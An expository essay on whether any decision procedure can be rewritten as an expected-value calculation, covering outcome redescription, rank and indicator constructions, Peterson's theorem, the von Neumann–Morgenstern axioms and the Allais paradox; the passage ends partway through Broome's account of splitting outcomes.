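# Can any decision procedure be rewritten as an expected-value calculation, and what does the rewriting assume?

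## Decision procedures, expected value and what counts as a rewriting

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they are uncertain of the outcome. Its best-known tool is the expected-value calculation. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the products, then picks the act with the largest sum. People also decide in other ways, such as keeping a promise because they made it or avoiding whichever option could go worst. Some writers hold that these differences are superficial, because any way of deciding can be rewritten as an expected-value calculation with suitable values and probabilities. Judging that claim requires knowing what goes into the calculation and what counts as a rewriting.

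### The parts of the calculation

An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world may be that the agent does not control, and an outcome is what results from an act in a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates these terms with a cook who may crack one more egg into an omelet. Adding the egg gives a large omelet if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Leaving it out gives a small omelet in either state. An act can then be treated as a function from states to outcomes, which is how the computer scientists Chu and Halpern define it in *Great Expectations. Part II*. The menu is the set of acts available in one decision problem.

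Two sets of numbers complete the apparatus. The probability P(s) measures how likely the agent takes state s to be, and the utility u(o) measures how much the agent values outcome o. With o(a, s) standing for the outcome of act a in state s, the expected value of an act is

EV(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(o(a, s))

where the sum runs over all the states. When the numbers u come from the agent's preferences between risky options, and not from a separate view about what is valuable, the usual name for the sum is expected utility.

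Suppose Ann has made a promise. If she keeps it, she brings about a certain benefit of 6. If she breaks it, she can try a plan that has a 0.8 chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and otherwise brings 0. Keeping the promise has an expected value of 6, and breaking it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Ann keeps her promise even though breaking it has the higher expected value.

Someone who still wants to describe Ann as a maximizer of expected value can repair the description in five places. The menu is the easiest to overlook. If Ann never regards breaking a promise as something she could do, her menu has only one act, and she keeps the promise whatever her utilities are. A second repair changes the outcomes, so that "a benefit of 10" becomes "a benefit of 10 obtained by breaking a promise", which may have a lower value. A third changes only the utilities. The last few units of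 benefit may matter less to Ann than the earlier ones, and with u(0) = 0 and u(6) = 6, keeping the promise has the higher expected utility if u(10) is below 7.5. A fourth changes the probabilities. Ann may think the plan is less likely to succeed than the stated odds imply, and any probability of success under 0.6 gives the observed choice. The fifth changes the combining rule. If Ann compares only the worst case of each act, a rule called maximin, she compares 6 with 0 and keeps her promise without weighting outcomes by their probabilities.

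The Stanford entry lists three components of expected utility theory: the utility function, the probability function and the norm that combines them. The two functions operate on a menu of options and a set of outcomes that are specified beforehand. Changes to the menu or the outcomes are easy to miss because the formula looks the same.

The formula uses the same P(s) for every act, so it assumes that the states are independent of Ann's choice. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two readings of this independence. On the probabilistic reading, supposing that Ann performs the act does not change the probability of the state; on the causal reading, the act does not influence the state. An example from the online forum LessWrong shows how the two can differ. The post *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory* weights each outcome by its probability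 given the act and leaves open how the agent estimates that probability. In response, a commenter imagined a robot that prefers there to be no fire and can switch off a fire alarm. A silent alarm is evidence that there is no fire, so a robot that treats switching the alarm off like any other observation of a silent alarm will switch it off to make a fire less likely. A robot that considers what switching it off would cause will leave it on. Both robots maximize expected value and have the same utilities, so "maximize expected value" does not determine what to do until the probabilities are specified.

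### Narrow and broad outcomes

Most attempts to rewrite a procedure that doesn't easily fit the expected-value form redescribe its outcomes, and whether they succeed depends on how much an outcome contains. A narrow outcome contains only what the act causes, which in Ann's case is the benefit. A broad outcome contains everything that would be true if she did the act, including the fact that she did it.

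On narrow outcomes, breaking the promise scores 8 and keeping it scores 6. On broad outcomes, both results of breaking include the fact that Ann broke a promise, whether or not the plan works. If that fact counts as minus 5, breaking scores 0.8 × (10 − 5) + 0.2 × (0 − 5) = 3, which is less than the 6 for keeping. A penalty of k lowers the score for breaking to 8 − k, so keeping scores higher with any penalty above 2.

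This is legitimate by the field's present standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors let consequences include any fact about the decision-maker's situation that matters to her, so a full description of a consequence would technically describe the whole world she is in. If it matters to Ann that she broke her word, a list of outcomes that omits this is incomplete.

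Something does change, though, when the outcomes become broad. An observer who knew only the benefits and the odds could have predicted that Ann would break her promise, and would have been wrong. An observer who first watches what Ann does and then sets the penalty cannot be wrong about that choice. The figure of minus 5 needs support from elsewhere, for instance from her other choices or from what she says about promises, before it tells anyone more than that she kept this one. (Philosophers who build rankings of outcomes to match whole systems of duties call the project consequentializing.)

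### The claim as a forum comment makes it

Further down the same LessWrong thread, a participant called choosing the act with the highest expected value "common to all decision theories". A reply disagreed, citing exceptions such as prospect theory, a descriptive theory in which people rescale probabilities before using them to make choices. The reply conceded that expected-value calculation is so flexible that "any decision procedure can be expressed in terms of" it, but added that procedures expressed this way may violate the calculation's usual assumptions.

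In one of the comment's two examples, the agent has preferences over acts, or more realistically over pairs of an act and an outcome, whereas the calculation assumes preferences over outcomes. Redefining the outcomes to include the acts makes the calculation work again, as the penalty of 5 did for Ann. The commenter still thought it worthwhile to distinguish consequentialist positions, which judge acts by their results, from deontological ones, which forbid or require some kinds of act even when another act would have better results.

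The other example is about probability, which enters the formula linearly, so if an outcome becomes twice as likely, its contribution to the sum doubles. If Ann treats a chance of 0.8 as though it were 0.5 but takes certainties at face value, breaking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her, less than the 6 she gets from keeping. The comment's repair is to count each pair of an outcome and its probability as a new outcome. "A benefit of 10 that had probability 0.8" and "a benefit of 10 that was certain" are then different outcomes and can have different utilities. Giving the first a utility of 6.25 makes the ordinary formula return 0.8 × 6.25 = 5, as required, while the certain benefit keeps its utility of 10.

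The arithmetic works, but the repair changes what u means. Originally, u measured how much Ann values getting something. Now the same benefit has one utility if it was likely and another if it was certain, and an agent who cares only about what she ends up with has no reason to value it differently in the two cases. The commenter again preferred to distinguish procedures that treat probabilities linearly from those that do not.

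A forum comment without a proof is weak support for a claim about every possible decision procedure. Still, the commenter was right to pair the claim that any procedure can be expressed as an expected-value calculation with the warning that the procedure may lose its character when rewritten this way. How strong the claim is depends on what "expressed" means, which the comment doesn't define.

### Three meanings of "rewrite"

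Whether every decision procedure can be rewritten as an expected-value calculation depends on what the rewriting has to reproduce. If it only has to give the same choice in one problem, the answer is yes, almost trivially. If it has to give the same choices in all problems while the utilities and probabilities stay fixed, the question is mathematical, and the answer depends on the procedure and on what the outcomes may include. If it has to reproduce the steps of thought by which the agent reaches the choice, the answer is often clearly no.

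Ann's case shows that a single choice is far from settling the matter. Suppose four versions of her, each with a different way of deciding, face the same three problems. In every problem, keeping the promise brings a certain 6, and only the reward for breaking it varies. Where that reward is uncertain, she gets 0 if she breaks the promise and the reward doesn't come.

| How Ann decides | Breaking brings 10 with probability 0.8 | Breaking brings 7 for certain | Breaking brings 20 with probability 0.8 |
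|---|---|---|---|
| She never breaks a promise | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| She picks the act with the best worst case | keeps (6 to 0) | breaks (7 to 6) | keeps (6 to 0) |
| She treats 0.8 as 0.5 | keeps (6 to 5) | breaks (7 to 6) | breaks (10 to 6) |
| She maximizes expected value and counts a broken promise as −5 | keeps (6 to 3) | keeps (6 to 2) | breaks (11 to 6) |

In the original problem all four keep the promise. If matching that choice is enough, the calculation in the bottom row rewrites every procedure above it, but it rewrites none of them across all three problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 11 makes the calculation match the choices of the Ann who never breaks a promise in all three columns. But if the reward is 40 with probability 0.8, breaking the promise still has the higher expected value, 21 to 6. For any fixed, finite penalty, some reward is large enough to outweigh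 it, unless rewards have a ceiling. Choosing a new penalty for each problem would match her choices, but it would violate the requirement that the utilities stay fixed.

Decision theorists normally use the demanding version. In the Stanford entry's definition, a utility function and a probability function represent an agent's preferences if, for every pair of gambles, the agent weakly prefers one to the other exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The same two functions must work for all the gambles. Representation theorems show that such functions exist when preferences satisfy certain axioms, and that the utilities are then unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units. This is more precise than what Ann's single choice revealed, which was only that her penalty, if she has one,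 is greater than 2. But an agent whose preferences violate one of the axioms has no such representation, at least while the description of the outcomes stays the same.

Chu and Halpern distinguish representing a preference ordering from representing a decision rule. An ordering of the acts in one problem has a representation if the calculation returns that ordering for some set of tastes and beliefs. A decision rule is a function that gives, for every decision problem to which it applies, either the acts the agent may choose or a ranking of the acts. Maximin is a rule because it takes anyone's utilities and returns a ranking. On Chu and Halpern's main definition, one rule represents another only if the translation gives the same ranking for every input and leaves the tastes and beliefs unchanged. This distinction matters for results that sound like a proof of the forum comment. *Great Expectations.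 Part I* (Chu and Halpern 2003) shows that every agent, "rational" or not, can be represented as a maximizer of generalized expected utility. The generalized version allows other operations to replace multiplication and addition, so the theorem does not show that the formula given above can represent every agent.

An expected-value calculation could match every choice an agent makes without matching the steps of her reasoning. A decision procedure, unlike a rule, consists of the steps by which an agent gets from the menu to a choice, so two procedures can follow the same rule. The Ann who never breaks promises notices that she has promised and stops there. She does not estimate the plan's chances, and she would not change her mind if they improved. Her counterpart in the bottom row estimates, multiplies and subtracts. Standard theory does not claim that these are the same activity. The encyclopedia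 article *Decision Theory* presents maximizing subjective expected utility as a way to assess the results of procedures, and allows that a rational agent may lack the concept of expected utility as long as she acts as if she maximized it.

Philosophers disagree about whether utility is more than an "as if" description. Some take it to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire or perceived goodness, while others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regard it as merely a convenient way to represent preferences. On the realist view, the minus 5 could be false of Ann even if it predicted everything she did, whereas on the other view it describes nothing beyond her preferences.

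A successful representation also doesn't establish how Ann ought to decide. In the January 2025 forum thread *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?*, Anthony DiGiovanni warned against confusing two claims. The first is that an agent whose preferences obey the axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility for some utility function. The second is that the agent ought to decide by maximizing expected value, with the values supplied by an axiology, a theory of what is good. A utility function fitted to Ann's choices could include a penalty of 5 for broken promises even if, on the best theory of what is good, a broken promise isn't bad in itself.

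## A rewriting that works for almost any choice

A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty for breaking a promise, but a cruder method works however large the reward is. One first runs the procedure to find out what it recommends, and then picks utilities that agree with the recommendation.

### From a ranking to utilities

Suppose the procedure ranks the acts in a finite menu completely and transitively. Completeness means that for any two acts, one ranks at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a ranks at least as high as c. Let r(a) be the number of acts in the menu that rank strictly below a.

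These numbers preserve the order. If a and b tie, the same acts lie below both, so r(a) = r(b). If a ranks above b, then b and everything below b lie below a, so r(a) is at least r(b) + 1.

Now describe outcomes broadly, so that each outcome includes the act that led to it, and give every possible outcome of a the utility r(a), whatever the state. Then

EV(a) = Σₛ P(s) × r(a) = r(a) × Σₛ P(s) = r(a)

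because the probabilities add up to 1. The act with the highest expected value is the act at the top of the ranking. The broad description matters here. If two acts with different ranks could lead to the same outcome, that outcome would need two utilities at once.

For the Ann who never breaks a promise, keeping gets rank 1 and breaking gets rank 0. The outcomes "a benefit of 10, promise broken" and "nothing, promise broken" both have utility 0, so breaking has an expected value of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0, against 1 for keeping. Raising the benefit to 40 doesn't change this, because "a benefit of 40, promise broken" also has utility 0. The same two ranks fit her choice between keeping and breaking in every such problem. However, they treat her as indifferent between two ways of keeping the promise, one worth 6 and one worth 3. If she prefers the larger benefit, we can give rank 2 to the way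 worth 6, rank 1 to the way worth 3, and rank 0 to breaking.

Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, attaches numbers to moral verdicts. In his example, Brutus has five options. Murdering Caesar and doing nothing are forbidden and get 0. Forcing Caesar to resign and putting him in prison are permissible and get 1. Kindly asking him to resign is supererogatory, meaning that it goes beyond what duty requires, and gets 2. The numbers reproduce the ranking, but maximizing them would require Brutus to ask kindly, even though the theory also permits the two options that get 1. Peterson suggests satisficing instead, on which an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough. Keeping the maximizing rule would mean giving all three permitted acts the same number, and the numbers would then no longer show which of them goes beyond duty.

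### Choices that vary with the menu

If an agent's choices all follow one ranking of a finite collection of acts, the ranks in that collection work for every menu drawn from it. Not everyone chooses like that. Suppose Ann keeps her promise when the only alternative is the risky plan. When she is also offered a much nastier way of breaking the promise, the plan seems mild by comparison and she goes ahead with it. Keeping the promise ranks above the plan in the first menu and below it in the second, so no single ranking gives both choices.

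A second construction handles this case by including the menu in the outcome as well. Let C(M) be the set of acts that the procedure permits from menu M. An outcome of act a, chosen from M, has utility 1 if a belongs to C(M) and 0 otherwise. Every outcome of an act chosen from a given menu again has the same utility, so the act's expected value is 1 or 0. In Ann's small menu, keeping gets 1 and the plan gets 0. In the larger menu, the plan gets 1, and both keeping and the nasty act get 0.

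The indicator fails if C(M) is empty, meaning that the procedure permits no act. Every act then has an expected value of 0, so maximizing expected value permits them all. Vallentyne (2007), in *Answers to Five Questions on Normative Ethics*, calls such situations prohibition dilemmas and thinks that logic alone cannot rule them out.

Without menu labels, no utilities can match a procedure that favors A over B, B over C, and C over A, because they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes the same obstacle for the Footian Procedure, the moral counterpart of the rank construction. The Footian Procedure ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives. Menu labels remove the obstacle in the three pairwise choices, because "A when B was the alternative" and "A when C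 was the alternative" are then different outcomes with separate utilities.

Incomplete rankings cause a less obvious problem. Say Ann has promised the same afternoon to her brother and to her sister. She regards helping either one as permissible, even when helping her sister comes with a small extra benefit, although she would rather help her sister with that benefit than without it. Fixed utilities can't represent this, because helping her brother would have to equal helping her sister both with and without the benefit, and those two options must have different utilities. Equal utilities would also imply that Ann is indifferent between helping her brother and helping her sister, when in fact she has no ranking of them. The indicator still reproduces what she permits in each menu.

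### Rankings that no utility function can match

A complete and transitive ranking of infinitely many options may still have a utility function. If the options can be listed as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each option's utility can be the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which xₙ ranks below it. This sum never exceeds 1. As with r, it preserves the order because a higher option's sum includes every term in a lower option's sum, plus the term for the lower option itself.

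Some rankings of larger collections have no utility function with real-number values, even though they are complete and free of cycles. The standard example, associated with the economist Gérard Debreu, is a lexical ranking, which compares options by one feature first and uses a second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. Let each option be a pair (x, y), where x is any real number from 0 to 1 and y is either 0 or 1. The pair with the larger x ranks higher, and if the x's are equal, the pair with the larger y does.

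Suppose a function u matched this ranking. For each x, the pair (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so there is an interval of numbers between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). If x′ is larger than x, then (x′, 0) ranks above (x, 1), so the whole interval for x′ lies above the interval for x. Each interval contains a fraction, and because the intervals don't overlap, every x from 0 to 1 would have a different fraction. But we can list all the fractions, and no list can include all the real numbers from 0 to 1, so there is no such u.

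If x is a benefit and y records whether a promise is kept, this is an agent who puts benefits first and lets promises settle only exact ties. The reverse priority gives no trouble. The function 2y + x puts every kept promise above every broken one and orders each group by benefit. Perhaps surprisingly, then, an absolute priority for promises is easier to write as a utility function here than a willingness to let them break ties. (This concerns the ranking of certain outcomes. Gambles impose further demands.)

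Menu labels also solve the problem in Debreu's example, because the indicator needs only a set of permitted options in each menu, not one scale for all options. The rewriting can still fail if a menu has infinitely many options. If the menu is all pairs with x below 1, for example, every option has a better one, so a rule that permits only the best option permits nothing.

### What the numbers no longer measure

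In both constructions, a given act has the same utility in every state, so any probabilities that add up to 1 give it the same expected value. For Ann, breaking her promise has an expected value of 0 whether her plan has a 0.8 or a 0.08 chance of success. An observer could not infer her beliefs from this representation, and news about the plan would not change the result.

That may be harmless for someone who never breaks promises, whose choice didn't depend on the odds anyway. It is odder for the Ann who treats a chance of 0.8 as 0.5, because the odds do matter to her. To copy her choices, we would have to work out her verdict at each set of odds by her own method and enter the result as a utility, so the expected-value formula would only return the number we had entered.

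The sizes of the numbers also carry no information beyond their order. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 give the same choices as 0, 1 and 1,000, because each act has only one utility and the acts stay in the same order. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, such a change can reverse a choice, as it did when Ann's utility for a benefit of 10 fell below 7.5. The distances between utilities matter when the agent must weigh a better result against a smaller chance of getting it, and the rank and indicator constructions remove this weighing.

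### Peterson's theorem

Peterson finds ordinal numbers, which convey only an order, unsatisfactory for a related reason. He points out that without meaningful distances between them, a moral theorist can't calculate expected utilities, average the results of a type of act or add up the value of successive decisions. He therefore wants cardinal numbers, whose distances are meaningful.

Graham Oddie and Peter Milne had already argued in 1991 that every moral theory has a cardinal counterpart. As Peterson reports the theorem, they assume that a moral theory sorts acts into finitely many categories, such as forbidden and permissible, and that the values of consequences are real numbers that satisfy the axioms of expected utility. They conclude that the counterpart orders acts in the same way as the original theory and that an act's value in it equals the act's objective expected utility. Peterson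 objects that these premises exclude views that many non-consequentialists hold. Some think that certain options are incomparable, and Nozick, on Peterson's reading, would regard violating a right as infinitely worse than respecting it.

Peterson's own theorem comes from R. Duncan Luce's work on choices that people make only with some probability. Peterson gives the probabilities a moral meaning. He uses the probability, written here as p(f, A), that act f has the highest moral status in menu A according to some theory. For example, a borrower who is fairly certain that he promised to return a library book today might assign a probability of 0.99 to being obliged to return it, leaving 0.01 for his doubt about whether he made the promise.

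The theorem's main condition is Luce's choice axiom. If menu A is part of a larger menu B, then

p(f, B) = p(f, A) × p(A, B)

for each act f in A, where p(A, B) is the probability that the top act in B is one of those in A. Peterson illustrates the original version with a restaurant guest choosing among two red and two white wines: her chance of ending up with a particular bottle should not depend on whether she first settles on a color. If the axiom and the laws of probability hold for B and all its subsets, and p(A, B) is never zero, there is a positive utility function u on the acts such that

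p(f, A) = u(f) / Σ u(g)

where the sum runs over all acts g in A. The function is unique except for its unit. The proof is short. Let u(f) be p(f, B) multiplied by any positive constant. By the axiom, p(f, A) equals p(f, B) divided by p(A, B), and p(A, B) is the sum of the probabilities p(g, B) for the acts in A. The constant cancels.

So an act's utility is the probability that it is the right one, in different units. Returning the library book has 99 times the utility of keeping it. If the borrower finds a note confirming his promise and becomes 99.9 percent sure that he should return the book, the ratio rises to 999, even though breaking the promise is no worse than before. Peterson represents the conviction that murder is infinitely worse than refraining from it by a probability close to 1 that one ought not to murder. This avoids infinite utilities, but the utilities then measure how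 confident someone is that murder is wrong instead of how bad murder is.

Peterson's u is related to the indicator. If the states differ in which act is right, and an act has utility 1 in the states where it is right and 0 in the others, its expected value is the probability that it is right. This is Peterson's u up to the choice of unit. The probabilities matter again, but only as uncertainty about which act is right. An agent who maximized this quantity would prefer an act with a 0.9 chance of being right to any act with a lower chance, even if the remaining 0.1 was the chance that it was murder.

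The choice axiom also rules out some coherent doubts. Suppose the borrower thinks there is a 0.6 chance that he promised, and that if he did, returning the book by hand and posting it are equally likely to be the better way. Hand delivery and posting then each have a 0.3 chance of being best, and keeping the book has a 0.4 chance. If hand delivery becomes impossible, the chance for posting rises to 0.6. The axiom requires posting's chance in the full menu to be 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.42, but it is 0.3, so no utility function of Peterson's kind fits the borrower's beliefs. A theory that definitely permits both ways of returning the book raises another problem, because each would have the highest status with probability 1 and the probabilities in the menu would add up to more than 1.

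This makes the theorem weaker than Peterson's claim that all moral theories can be put in consequentialist form. Peterson, who repeats the claim in *A Royal Road to Consequentialism?* (2010), also uses it to argue for consequentialism. Lowry and Peterson (2012) take a different approach in *Cost-benefit analysis and non-utilitarian ethics*, where they argue that filters on the inputs or outputs of a cost-benefit analysis can account for a wide range of theories of rights, including absolute ones. A filter that removes rights violations before the calculation starts would change the set of options and could leave the utilities unchanged.

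### Gimmicks and more informative representations

In *Moral Complications and Moral Structures* (1968), the philosopher Robert Nozick remarked that it may always be possible to produce a "gimmicky real-valued function" whose maximization mirrors someone's moral views in a particular area. He contrasted this with a maximizing structure that accounts for those views "in an interesting way". The indicator is clearly gimmicky, because its values are the verdicts written as 1 and 0.

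On Vallentyne's account, a theory can be goal-directed without aiming at anything morally good, as with the instruction to maximize the number of cows in Manitoba. A teleological theory, by contrast, bases the permissibility of acts on the moral goodness of their outcomes. The cow goal is absurd as a moral theory, but one can count the cows without first knowing which acts are permitted. Nobody can work out the indicator's values without that knowledge, because the values depend on the theory's verdicts. So although maximizing the indicator looks like pursuing a goal, the theory it copies need not be teleological.

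Whether a gimmick is objectionable depends on its purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers consequentialize to show that consequentialist and other theories differ only in notation, and others to put a theory in a form that decision theory can handle. Both groups can accept a gimmicky ranking of outcomes, but it is a problem for those who offer the ranking as the reason acts are right or wrong.

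A more informative representation would start with features of the options. *What Matters and How It Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) represents a very large class of moral theories by specifying which properties matter in a given context and how they matter. In Ann's case, the properties might be the size of the benefit and whether the act breaks a promise. A rule for combining these properties implies a verdict about a menu Ann has never faced, whereas the indicator is undefined for that menu until we know what she would choose.

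## Fixed outcomes, and outcomes redescribed to remove a conflict

The rank and indicator constructions can represent almost any procedure because they let us choose the utilities after seeing the procedure's verdicts, and describe outcomes in as much detail as we need. If we instead fix the list of outcomes in advance and require a single utility function to order every gamble over them, expected utility rules out some patterns of choice, including a few that many people find reasonable.

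### The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a function exists. Their theory concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the familiar conditions on rankings, applied to lotteries. Continuity requires that, for any three lotteries L₁, L₂ and L₃ in descending order of preference, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between L₂ and a gamble that gives L₁ with probability p and L₃ otherwise.

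The fourth axiom, independence, requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when we mix both with a third in the same proportion. Let L₁ ≽ L₂ mean that the agent likes L₁ at least as much as L₂. Then, for every L₃ and every p above 0 and up to 1,

L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p} ≽ {L₂, p; L₃, 1 − p}

where {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p} gives L₁ with probability p and L₃ otherwise. According to Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's own axioms of 1947 did not include this condition, which later writers made explicit.

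According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, and u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The proof for finitely many outcomes starts with the best outcome, B, and the worst, W, and sets u(B) = 1 and u(W) = 0. By continuity, every other outcome x has a probability u(x) such that the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that gives B with probability u(x) and W otherwise. If Ann's best and worst outcomes are benefits of 10 and 0, and she is indifferent between a certain 6 and a 0.8 chance of 10, then u(6) = 0.8. Independence allows us to replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble between B and W without making the lottery better or worse. Only B and W then remain, and the total probability of B is Σᵢ pᵢ × u(xᵢ), the expected utility of the original lottery. Because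 the agent prefers a larger chance of B, she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

This argument assumes that she treats a lottery over lotteries like a single lottery with the same overall odds. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries, and most versions of the theory build it into their mathematics.

A few comparisons fix these utilities, which, unlike the indicator, then determine the agent's preferences between all other lotteries. Some agents have preferences that such utilities can't represent. Suppose Ann would rather keep her promise and get 10 than keep it and get 6, but won't take any risk of breaking it, however small, to get the extra 4. No probability makes her indifferent between keeping her promise and getting 6 for certain, and a gamble between keeping it and getting 10 or breaking it, so she violates continuity. A function that puts every kept promise above every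 broken one can rank her certain options correctly, but its expected value doesn't rank her gambles correctly.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives probabilities from preferences between acts instead of taking them as given. If the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a unique probability function as well as a utility function. Savage also requires every assignment of outcomes to states to count as an act, which causes trouble when descriptions of outcomes mention the act or the menu. The sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence, requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the preference between them depend only on what happens in the other states. The two conditions are not mathematically equivalent, though Mongin finds that early participants in the debate often treated them as the same.

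### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in 1952. In a version with dollars, an agent chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 0.89, $5 million with probability 0.10 and nothing with probability 0.01. Separately, she chooses between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people prefer the sure $1 million in the first choice and the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the second.

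No utility function for money gives both preferences. Preferring the sure million requires

u(1m) > 0.89u(1m) + 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring the 10 percent ticket requires

0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m),

which is the reverse. The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of u, so it makes no difference how quickly additional money loses its value for the agent.

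A gamble G that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise shows where independence fails. An 11 percent chance of G gives a 10 percent chance of $5 million. The sure million can be split into an 11 percent chance of a million and an 89 percent chance of a million. The mixed gamble replaces the 11 percent part with an 11 percent chance of G. One ticket offers an 11 percent chance of a million and the other an 11 percent chance of G, each with an 89 percent chance of nothing. By independence, the 89 percent part that the options in each choice share should not matter, so both choices should follow the agent's preference between a million and G.

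An urn with 100 numbered balls brings out the conflict with the sure-thing principle.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| 11 percent ticket | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 10 percent ticket | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

The sure million and the mixed gamble differ only on balls 1 to 11, and they differ there exactly as the two tickets do.

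Mongin argues that Allais meant his example as a claim about the "rational man", not the "real man", though many economists later treated it as experimental evidence against expected utility. Allais thought a very prudent person could reasonably choose this way, because certainty is worth protecting when the sure prize is already large. He also argued that a 1 percent chance of nothing matters more when it stands alone than when it raises an 89 percent chance of nothing to 90 percent. If these reasons are good, defenders of expected utility can't simply dismiss the choices as mistakes.

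### Splitting "nothing" into two outcomes

The conflict disappears if getting nothing from the mixed gamble is a different outcome from getting nothing from a ticket. Someone who loses the mixed gamble has also given up a sure million. Let u(nothing) = 0, u(nothing after giving up a sure million) = −2, u(1m) = 1 and u(5m) = 1.2. The mixed gamble then has an expected utility of

0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99

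against 1 for the sure million. The 10 percent ticket has 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12, and the 11 percent ticket has 0.11 × 1 = 0.11. Both of Allais's choices now maximize expected utility. Without the split, the mixed gamble would have had an expected utility of 1.01 and the agent would have taken it.

With these values for money, any utility below −1 for the regretful outcome makes refusing the gamble the choice with the higher expected utility. For someone to whom $5 million is worth five times as much as $1 million, the utility would have to be below −39. She would have to mind the lost opportunity more than she values $39 million, which is hard to believe of most people. If the utilities stay fixed, they also have consequences for new choices. Suppose we keep the 10 percent chance of $5 million, reduce the chance of nothing from 0.01 to q, and give the rest of the probability to $1 million. The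 gamble's expected utility is then 0.12 + (0.90 − q) − 2q = 1.02 − 3q, which exceeds 1 if q is below about 0.0067. An agent with these utilities should then accept the gamble. If she still refuses, we have assigned the wrong utilities or described the outcomes incorrectly.

The Stanford entry describes a more systematic version by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson, who let an agent's values cover what would have happened if she had chosen differently. She can then rank "I got nothing, and would have been guaranteed nothing" above "I got nothing, and would have been guaranteed something".

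### A parent's coin toss and a guest's apple

A parent has one treat and two children, a son and a daughter. She is indifferent between giving it to the son and giving it to the daughter, but she prefers to toss a coin. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of problem in 1967 about the fair distribution of benefits in a society. If giving the treat to either child has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so it is no better than giving the treat away directly. No other utilities would make the toss better than both alternatives, because an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. The parent's preference for the toss violates independence, which requires her to stay indifferent when each of the two outcomes is mixed half and half with the son getting the treat. The first mixture gives the treat to the son for certain, and the second is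 the coin toss.

Redescription adds to each outcome how the child got the treat. If "the son gets it by a fair toss" and "the daughter gets it by a fair toss" each have a utility of 1.2, while either child's getting it outright stays at 1, the toss has an expected utility of 1.2. This also fits a parent who doesn't want to toss again after the coin has landed, because the result is already fair. But a coin that favors the son nine to one is presumably less fair than an even one, so "the son gets it by a 90–10 toss" needs its own utility, as does the outcome of a toss with any other bias. The probability then affects the calculation twice, as a weight and as part of what the parent cares about.

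In an example from the economist Amartya Sen that involves no chance, a polite guest takes nothing when only one apple is left, but takes an apple when there are two. If the outcomes are described only as "an apple" and "nothing", he prefers nothing in the first menu and an apple in the second. This violates the contraction property, which requires that an option chosen from a larger menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Both choices maximize utility if taking the last apple has a utility of −1, taking nothing 0, and taking an apple while leaving another 1.

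The split works like a menu label but includes only the feature of the menu that matters to the guest, so it also applies to menus he hasn't faced. For example, if it is impolite to take the last fruit but not the last of its kind, then the apple in a bowl with one apple and five pears counts as an ordinary apple. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, instead argued from such cases that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. On that view, violating the contraction property doesn't by itself show that the guest has made a mistake.

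### Broome's rule for splitting outcomes

If we may split outcomes whenever choices seem to violate an axiom, no choices can count against the axiom. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) recall in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa worried about the repair of Allais's case that "no longer is zero the same as zero". The philosopher John Broome developed the worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home.

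These preferences form a cycle. Maurice explains that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas staying home when he could have gone to Rome would not. If these count as two different outcomes, he ranks home instead of Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home instead of mountaineering. Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent this order. But anyone with cyclical preferences could split outcomes this way, with or without a reason like Maurice's, and transitivity would then rule out no preferences.

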